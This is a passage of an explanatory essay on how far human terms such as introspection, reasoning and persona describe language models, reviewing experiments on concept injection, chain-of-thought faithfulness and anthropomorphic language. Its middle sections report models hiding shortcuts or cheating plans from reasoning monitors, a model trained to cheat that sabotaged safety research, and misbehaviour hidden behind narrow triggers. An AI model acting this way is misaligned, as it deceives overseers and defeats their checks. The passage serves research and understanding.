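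That explanation correctly shows why 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't describe what the network did. Many people in the training text explain addition this way. As with reports of loneliness, nothing in pre-training checks the model's words against what happens inside it.

Other self-reports might still depend on what happens inside the network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by putting a known state into the network and asking the model about it. Anthropic first published the experiments in October 2025. To get a pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the network's activity after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that experimenters could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it noticed one. Lindsey added the dust pattern to the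 network's activity from the last part of this prompt onwards.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and then named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from the odd word in its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

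Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it kept answering no. This suggests that the injection didn't simply make the model more likely to say yes. The result also doesn't seem to come from the pattern creating a tendency to talk about dust, with the claim to detect a thought serving only as a way to bring it up. The success rate was 18 per cent even when the prompt let the model discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

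In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, the model also described how the thought felt, but nobody can check these descriptions, and they may be invented.

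In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenters put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's turn and asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. If they also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier internal activity, not only on the visible text.

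### Replications and a rival explanation

Researchers have since found similar effects in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the main result in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and found signs of it in two larger models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model wrote as a post-trained assistant, which fits Lindsey's finding that base models did no better than chance.

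Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying what it was. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Detecting an injection and identifying its content therefore seem to be separate abilities, and "the model noticed that it was thinking about dust" would often be an overstatement.

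In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models detect. In Lindsey's main experiment, every trial was either normal or had an injection, so a model that only registered that its state was unusual would do as well as one that registered interference with its activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they did not interfere with the model's activity but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

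Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both often described the obsession trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from prompt manipulation. Singh and colleagues could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used because it is not available outside Anthropic.

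Lindsey found that Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected at the same point, so they don't simply confuse injected concepts with text. But this is different from recognising where an unusual state came from. Singh and colleagues also argue that no success rate could prove introspection in the strong sense of a system representing its own states as states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a layer became too large might detect most injections, but nobody would call it self-awareness. Lindsey concedes that the experiments don't directly demonstrate such representations.

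Training may improve models' reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with seven billion weights to report injected concepts, and the model then identified some concepts that were not in its training. Singh and colleagues worry that such training may create a special mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. That might not matter to a user who wants accurate reports, as long as the mechanism also covered the states the user asks about. So far it covers injected concepts, but not how a model added two numbers.

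### Whether the chain of thought shows the computation

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and products often label it "thinking". It seems to be better evidence of the model's reasoning than an explanation given afterwards, because the model produces it while working towards the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39 per cent.

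Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the penalty appear to work. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks learned to hide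 the plans and still often cheated.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) object to calling a model's intermediate tokens thinking. They argue that developers train models to produce these tokens because they lead to more correct answers, and that nothing guarantees the tokens mean what a reader takes them to mean. According to Millière and Buckner's summary of this group's evidence, whether a chain of thought is logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains of thought.

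These results are a good reason not to treat a convincing chain of thought as proof that the model reached its answer that way, but writing out steps can still help the model reach an answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before producing a token. Once it writes an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the prompt, and the next pass can build on it. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve problems with many dependent steps that they could not solve in a single pass. This is probably also why spelling out "DEEPSEEK" helped DeepSeek-R1 count the Ds.

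Written reasoning can be necessary for a model's answer even if the model doesn't use its apparent meaning, since even nonsense tokens give the network more passes in which to compute. Experimenters can check whether the model uses the meaning of a step by changing it, much as they changed the board represented inside Othello-GPT. If they replace a 7 with an 8 halfway through a calculation and the final answer changes to match, the model was using the number's value.

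The need for intermediate text also helps explain the result with the hints. A model can take a professor's suggestion into account in a single pass, without writing it down, but it can't do a long calculation that way. A chain of thought is therefore probably better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of why it preferred one answer to another.

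## When do human terms predict what a model will do?

People routinely predict what chatbots will write without measuring anything inside them. Someone who insults a shop's chatbot can expect a polite reply because a polite assistant would give one, though nobody could work this out by hand from the model's billions of weights. The probabilistic description suggests why these predictions succeed. The most likely continuation of a text depends on who seems to be writing it, so a model that predicts text well has to account for what kind of person that is.

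### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot as playing the part set out in its hidden instructions, usually that of a helpful assistant. Words like "believes" and "wants" then apply to the character, while the model itself has no beliefs or goals. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might name France, the 2018 winner, as champion. A user could predict this by imagining a truthful, knowledgeable person who had heard no news since 2018.

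Describing a model as playing a character also helps distinguish kinds of falsehood. Made-up answers vary when the user regenerates them, as tests of semantic entropy show, while a truthful character with wrong information keeps giving the same answer. A deceptive character is harder to detect. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A tester who thinks of the character as a liar would therefore know to play both buyers in separate conversations and compare the answers, which will contradict each other.

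The comparison with an actor fails in one respect, because an actor settles on a part in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it never chose one. Shanahan and colleagues say the model maintains a "superposition", a probability distribution over all the objects or characters that still fit the text. A model could avoid this by writing down its choice in text the user doesn't see, as many current models can in their chain of thought.

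Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they were unsure whether the comparison would survive post-training.

### How training could select a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training works as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Training on a reply raises the probability of the characters who would have given it. They argue that one can predict what an assistant system will do by asking what the Assistant would do. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing Hamlet's.

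A toy calculation with Bayes' rule shows how the selection might work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of the characters the Assistant might be are malicious and the rest are helpful. Malicious characters insert an unrequested security flaw into 30 per cent of the code they write, and helpful ones do so by accident in 0.1 per cent. The developers then train the model on one piece of code with such a flaw.

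| Character | Share before | Chance of an unrequested flaw | Share × chance | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2% | 30% | 0.00600 | 86% |
| Helpful | 98% | 0.1% | 0.00098 | 14% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products. If the user had asked for the flaw and both kinds of character complied equally often, the example would favour neither kind, so the malicious share would stay at 2 per cent.

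The result depends strongly on which characters are in the pool. Suppose 10 per cent are careless and leave flaws in 20 per cent of their code, which reduces the helpful share to 88 per cent. One flawed example then raises the careless share to about 74 per cent and the malicious share to 22 per cent. After ten such examples, the malicious share would be about 92 per cent, because malicious characters write flawed code somewhat more often than careless ones. If both wrote it equally often, more examples would not change their shares relative to each other. So unless we specify independently who writes insecure code, the account can be made to fit any outcome afterwards by choosing a suitable character.

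### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues ran an experiment much like the toy example. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three datasets used to train the models.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the model learns to write | Result on questions unrelated to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Code with security flaws and no warning | Broad misbehaviour |
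| Secure | The same coding help | Secure code | No broad misbehaviour |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code as in the first dataset | No broad misbehaviour |

After training on the first dataset, models praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The flawed code was identical in the first and third datasets, so the difference in the models' behavior came from the request in the prompt, as the toy calculation would suggest.

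*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Training on insecure code worsened its results by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and 13.4 on a general alignment benchmark. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in two GPT models and two large Qwen models. Alignment scores fell after the insecure-code training in all four. However, an earlier study found no such effect in Qwen3-32B.

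These changes are large but much smaller than the calculation suggests. If thousands of flawed examples counted as independent evidence, malice would be practically certain. Marks and colleagues agree that viewing training strictly as Bayesian updating is too strong. The calculation helps predict the direction in which a model's behaviour will change, but it predicts the size of the change poorly.

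Another result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fits the calculation badly. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change. In the toy example, starting with 0.2 per cent malicious characters instead of 2 per cent would reduce their share after one flaw from 86 to 38 per cent, so a well-aligned model should be harder to corrupt. Part of the correlation may arise because such a model has more alignment to lose. The paper suggests a cause inside the network: if a model's good behaviour depends mostly on a single direction in its internal activity, disturbing that direction does more damage.

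The persona account also covers odder cases. One model trained to use archaic names for birds then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Researchers knew of such results before Marks and colleagues set out the account, so the results are weak evidence that it can predict anything new. A better test is to change the characters in the pre-training text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of badly behaved AI made the assistant behave worse after post-training, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

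### Requested flaws and stray triggers

Developers have used the effect of the educational dataset as a remedy, called inoculation prompting. Anthropic found that a Claude model trained to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the training prompts included an explicit request to cheat, this broader misbehaviour disappeared. Anthropic compares the two cases to a child who learns to bully and one who learns to act the part of a bully in a school play.

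Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehaviour can go undetected. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and asked it eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave almost no misaligned answers. But when they surrounded the same questions with a remark about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. A version trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the remark. The effect barely appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

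In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They conclude that a model can learn different characters for different contexts. The persona account allows for this, since the prompt is also evidence about who is speaking, but somebody who had seen only the road-trip answers would not have predicted the misaligned answers on the fishing trip.

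Some of the triggers are hard to explain in terms of human psychology. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with ordinary examples. The instructions during training included "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the trained models their name, using the same unusual answer format as in the 90 examples. Most of the models nearly always answered "Hitler" when given this instruction, and seldom or never did without it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led models to answer "Hitler" at a substantial rate, though results varied greatly between training runs.

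*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious behaved well by default, but that the instruction "You write secure code" could make them misbehave again. A person would understand that instruction as a request for good behaviour, but its resemblance to the training prompts predicts the result better than its meaning does.

### Traits inside the network

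Marks and colleagues review several studies that found something like characters in models' internal activity. There would be no particular reason to expect this if characters were only a convenient way of talking. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o, which they called "toxic persona", that became more active after training had made the model misbehave. Turning the feature up increased the misbehaviour, and turning it down reduced it. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, which suggests that the later training had drawn on a type of character the model already represented.

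Chen and colleagues (2025) identified "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Pushing the activity along one of these directions produces the trait. Training data, hidden instructions and examples in the prompt can also shift the activity along these directions. The "evil" vector partly breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so the label covers several behaviours that a tester can look for separately.

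The "Assistant axis", from a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, measures how closely a model's internal activity matches its usual character, the Assistant. The Assistant lies near one end of the axis, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activity toward the other end, models seemed to lose their identity as AI assistants. Emotional conversations also shifted the activity in that direction, and the models then behaved less like the Assistant. The axis already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters.

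This is the best evidence that trait words can refer to something in the network that affects its output, but it may be somewhat one-sided. Marks and colleagues point out that researchers may find representations left over from pre-training easier to interpret than new ones, so current methods could make characters look more important than they are.

A useful internal measurement doesn't have to correspond to a trait. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined why narrow training makes a model misbehave on some questions more than others. They could predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question before the training. Saying that the model has become malicious would not distinguish between the questions.

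### Language without a mind

The literary scholar Leif Weatherby rejects the debate about whether AI is like a person. According to the newsletter Robots for the Rest of Us, his book *Language Machines* argues that language models prove language needs neither minds nor intentions, because they have neither and still produce meaningful language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also start from the premise that models lack intentions, but conclude that their output is meaningless. Weatherby sees no point in arguing over how clever or ethical these systems are, and thinks people should study what such "culture machines" reveal about the culture and politics that shape us.

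Someone who uses the persona account can accept that a model has no mind. Literary critics discuss Hamlet's motives without supposing he had a brain, and "the Assistant is subversive" can mean that the model will produce certain kinds of text together. Emergent misalignment even looks like a subject for Weatherby's approach, because human writing associates sabotage with malice and the models seem to have reproduced that association.

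There is still reason to discuss how these systems behave. A model that gives dangerous medical advice can hurt people whether or not it intends to, so someone has to predict when it will give such advice. Shanahan and colleagues made a similar point about role play in 2023, arguing that a user tricked by a chatbot into sending real money would take little comfort in learning that it was only playing a part.

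### Mistakes that no character would make

Models with advanced mathematical abilities have made errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 and miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare these errors to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong or may have been mistaken. Either way, the line is an attempt to write the character. It would count against the persona account only if it served some other purpose, such as sending a coded message in the digits.

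This reply could excuse almost any strange mistake, since one can always blame the author's limits. It is more convincing when researchers can measure those limits separately. They can for letter counting, because the model receives tokens instead of letters. The error about 9.11 is harder to excuse this way, since the same models solve much more difficult problems.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made a stranger mistake when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, but began its answer with "No", then reversed itself and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. They guess that the model represents the Assistant both as someone who spots trick questions and as someone knowledgeable, and fails to combine the two.

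A user who knew only that the Assistant was knowledgeable would have predicted "Yes". The probabilistic description explains the case with fewer assumptions. A wrong token had a high probability at the start, and the model could correct it only by writing more. Automated searches have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, although no character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues say these strings interfere with the model's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting a novelist drunk would affect the novel. They accept that the account is better at predicting what the Assistant will try to do than how well the model will do it.

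### Goals outside the character

Marks and colleagues also doubt that the Assistant explains everything an assistant system does. They describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

One experiment counts against the simplest form of the second view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose a task, and the message stopped just before the result. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it still favoured whichever side led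 to the task Claude preferred, while its base model gave each side about half the probability.

The model was writing the user's turn, so the Assistant's preferences should not affect how the user's coin lands. The model may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything it writes. Other evidence makes a hidden agent with its own preferences less likely. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model might.

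Post-training might instead create a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, Bob would be telling the truth, but the user would still be misled, and an investigator who looked only for a dishonest character would miss the problem.

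Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could make the persona account less complete. They noticed no such decline in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement.

### Model, thread or character

When someone says that a chatbot is loyal or remembers a conversation, it is unclear what "the chatbot" refers to. Chalmers, quoted and summarised by Congdon, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to a model or a piece of hardware. He has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new being, often with a name such as "Aura", has emerged from their conversations. Aura can't be the weights, which are only numbers until a computer uses them. It can't be a particular machine, because a service may move one conversation between machines and run many conversations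 on each. A product can also change models partway through a conversation without seeming to end it.

Chalmers therefore identifies the interlocutor with a thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the conversation so far. He compares this to the TV series *Severance*, in which one body has separate sets of memories for work and home. The thread is like one set of memories, and the model is more like the body. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes another of Chalmers's comparisons, to an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world. It adds that a chatbot differs from a fictional character like Frodo because it responds to what a particular person writes. This is a fair objection to the comparison with Hamlet, who can't answer the audience.

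Congdon mostly accepts the idea of a thread but thinks it suggests too much continuity. If a user tells a chatbot to behave as a Python interpreter and output only code, the thread continues with all its memory, but the helpful conversationalist is gone. Congdon also expects that two companies' models could take turns writing single tokens and still produce a coherent reply, though he hasn't tried it. He concludes that any identity exists only for one token at a time, as a product of the weights and the preceding text. This describes the computation accurately, but a user who wants to know whether the chatbot will remember something needs to think in terms of an entity that lasts longer than one token.

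*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's self, including around an instance, a model or a persona. The right choice for prediction depends on the claim being made.

| Claim | What it is about | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| "It will refuse to help with this" | The Assistant | A prompt that brings out a different character |
| "It remembers what I said about my trip" | The thread | A new conversation without saved memories |
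| "It miscounts letters" | The model | New weights, or spelling the word out first |
| "It can book the flight" | The assistant system | The loss of a tool or a password |

"Aura is loyal to me" combines two of these. Aura's memories belong to one thread, but loyalty is a trait of the character the model writes there, and a later prompt can change that character without deleting anything from the thread.

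## What does human language about models do to readers, users and researchers?

Describing a machine in human terms can be inaccurate but harmless, as when someone says that their printer hates them. Critics argue that describing AI this way does harm, because it leads readers to trust the systems too much or lose sight of the companies behind them. These are claims about people, so researchers can test them by experiment, and several have.

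### How common the language is

News writers use mental verbs for AI less than one might expect. SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026) describes a study in which Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and two colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for mental verbs, such as "learns", "means" and "knows", used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". The most frequent verb with "AI" was "needs", with 661 instances, and with "ChatGPT" it was "knows", with only 32.

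Many of these instances weren't human-like. "AI needs large amounts of data" is much like "the car needs gas", while "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing a person. But the search covered only two names and one class of verb. It would have missed "the chatbot thinks", as well as nouns such as "hallucination" and "assistant", so the counts are a minimum.

In research papers, human-like language seems to be common and growing. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured it with a method called AnthroScore. The method blanks out the word for the system in a sentence and uses RoBERTa, a small language model that fills in blanks, to calculate which pronouns would fit:

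score = log([P(he) + P(she)] ÷ P(it))

As an invented example, suppose that in "The model argues that the claim is false", "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.3 and "it" gets 0.2. The score is then about 0.4, and any score above zero counts as human-like. If the probabilities for "The model outputs a number" are 0.02 and 0.6, the score is about −3.4. Ibrahim and Cheng counted the abstracts that contained at least one human-like sentence.

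| Abstracts | Period | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers that mention a system, network or model | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| The papers among these that mention language models | Same | Over 40% | 48% |
| Papers in computational linguistics | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

The jump from 11 per cent in 2022 to 34 per cent in January 2023 comes from comparing two different collections, so only the trend within each row means much. Part of each trend may also reflect a change in subject matter. Papers on dialogue systems, ethics and the analysis of models had the highest rates, and papers on syntax had some of the lowest. Dialogue systems answer questions, which parsers don't do, so papers will contain more human-like verbs as a field moves from parsers to chatbots, even if its writers are no less careful.

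### Does wording change how much people trust a system?

Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. They showed 954 participants eight pairs of invented products, such as two AI tutors. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, got a human-like description and the other got a neutral one. The human-like descriptions presented a product as knowing or deciding things, acting independently, having neurons, or talking with its users.

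When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the neutral one 2,441 times, or 51 per cent against 49. Chance could easily produce that gap. If we treat the choices as independent, the true share for the human-like description is probably between 49.6 and 52.4 per cent, so a large average effect is unlikely.

Some products were exceptions. Participants tended to favor human-like wording for personal assistants and systems that recommend things, and in one of the two rounds they tended to favor the other wording for drones. Words like "know" and "decide" seemed to increase trust in the first round, but the products described that way were those same assistants and recommenders. When the second round described these products as independent agents instead, people still leaned towards the human-like versions, so the type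 of product probably mattered more than the type of wording. Another weakness of the design is that participants had to choose one product even if they trusted neither, and some wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts and measured more opinions. Its 815 US participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral wording. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

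Hou and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors, which show how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, 12 of 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that wording made no meaningful difference, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven measures favoured no difference, five were inconclusive, and one, on whether AI will match human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect.

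The articles about risk did change people's opinions, whereas a change of vocabulary had no clear effect on them. After reading about risk, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. They also used more human terms when they described a chatbot conversation in their own words. The experiment lasted a single session, though, and Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could add up over years of reading.

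The way a model is described can also change what people think it is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities. The average was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the other groups, and a second experiment with 604 people found the same pattern. But although the companion group attributed more mental capacities to the models, it trusted their output less than the tool group did (4.31 against 4.77).

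In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 American adults rated ChatGPT's mental capacities and answered questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, though it actually came from earlier participants, and could change their own. When the two answers conflicted, people switched 58 per cent of the time.

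People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by roughly three percentage points for every ten points on a 100-point scale. Those who thought it had more feelings switched somewhat less. Ratings of consciousness correlated at −0.10 with switching, and the data gave strong evidence against a positive relationship. Yet people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Measuring only stated trust would have missed this difference between what people said and what they did.

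These are correlations, because Colombatto and colleagues didn't vary how they described ChatGPT. Somebody who had already found it useful might both call it intelligent and follow its advice. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) reports similar correlations. Perceived intelligence was correlated with every kind of trust measured, while perceived human-likeness was correlated only with the belief that the assistant was benevolent.

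How a chatbot writes may matter more than how others describe it. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots across more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people. Warmth and competence both predicted trust, but only warmth also predicted how human the chatbot seemed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for the impression of a mind that fluent text can create. If that impression is strong, replacing "thinks" with "processes" in an article is unlikely to remove it.

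| Study | What the researchers varied | Result | Causal evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Words in a product description | No overall effect on trust | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues | Words in a set of articles | Little or no immediate effect on opinions | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | The whole message of a video | The companion video raised belief in mental capacities | Yes, but for the message as a whole, not for single words |
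| Kadambi and colleagues | The chatbot's own manner | Warmth and competence predicted trust | Yes, for the chatbot's manner |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Nothing about ChatGPT's description | Rated intelligence went with taking advice | No |

### Names that researchers give their own work

A verb may have little influence on ordinary readers, but researchers build on the names they choose. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics" in AI, a mnemonic being a name that reminds a programmer what part of a program is for. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, since the loop would run in exactly the same way if it were called LOOP7. McDermott warned that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

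*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) gives later examples, including an IBM executive's statement that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. It adds that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure. A program that does well on a test of "reading comprehension" then seems to comprehend what it reads, even if it used a shortcut to answer the questions.

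Ibrahim and Cheng think the deeper problem is a set of assumptions that can survive a change of wording. They discuss five:

- Human-like methods are the best way to train models.
- A model must reason about human values to be safe and helpful.
- Tests of a model's abilities should resemble tests of people.
- Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgements, such as that a model intended to deceive.
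- Talking to a model works like talking to a person.

The first assumption affects how developers get models to solve hard problems. Because people often reason in words, it seems natural for a model to write out its steps. Each time the software picks a token, it discards whatever the network's final vector contained about the alternatives. Ibrahim and Cheng describe a method by Hao and colleagues that feeds the final vector back into the network as the next input instead of picking a token, so the model can carry out intermediate steps without putting them into words.

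Someone who took "thinking" to mean talking to oneself might overlook the alternative of representing intermediate steps as vectors. The drawback is that people can't read vectors. The most successful lie detector in Cooney and colleagues' tests read the chain of thought, so there is reason to keep intermediate steps in words even if another format gives better answers.

Some of Ibrahim and Cheng's other examples are less convincing. They call the idea that models should read text in pieces of words a human-like assumption, since such pieces feel natural to people. But few people would find a piece such as "EEP", from "DEEPSEEK", natural. Their counts show that human terms are common, and their examples show that alternatives exist, but neither shows that the terms delayed the alternatives. They also acknowledge that human comparisons helped produce chain-of-thought prompting and instruction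 tuning, and they want researchers to use both human comparisons and alternatives to them.

### One word with two meanings

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that AI researchers and companies benefit from words that have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad human one. They call this strategic polysemy (a polysemous word has several related meanings). It allows what they call "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", in which a speaker uses a technical term that evokes its familiar meaning, then falls back on the technical meaning if someone objects.

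"Agent" is one of their main examples. In everyday use, an agent has goals, deliberates, and may be morally responsible for what it does. In computer science, the word can mean little more than a program that maps inputs to actions. Google describes AI agents as systems that "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users" and have some autonomy to make decisions. Headlines such as "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" use the everyday meaning. If a critic objects that software can't be to blame, the company can say it only meant a program that runs in a loop.

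The same thing happens in research. In an influential 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues explicitly left open whether a network that writes intermediate steps is "actually" reasoning. But more people read a paper's title than its caveats, and this title says that such prompting "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

LaCroix and colleagues call the practice strategic because its effects are foreseeable and because it brings funding, publicity and sales, though they don't claim that every speaker means to deceive. In the statistics blog post *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, Jessica adds that the problem has grown as the technology has improved. When programs barely worked, everyone could see that "learning" was an aspiration. Now it is harder to tell whether a human term is a convenient way to predict a system, a scientific claim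 or a marketing device.

The examples show that writers switch between meanings, but not how often this misleads readers. Measuring that would take an experiment, and the one by Hou and colleagues suggests that the immediate effect is small. The broad, everyday meaning may also be partly correct. A coding agent that runs a test and tries something else when it fails does pursue a goal in a fairly ordinary sense, though it isn't morally responsible, so each part of the everyday meaning needs its own evidence.

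### Does "the AI decided" hide the people responsible?

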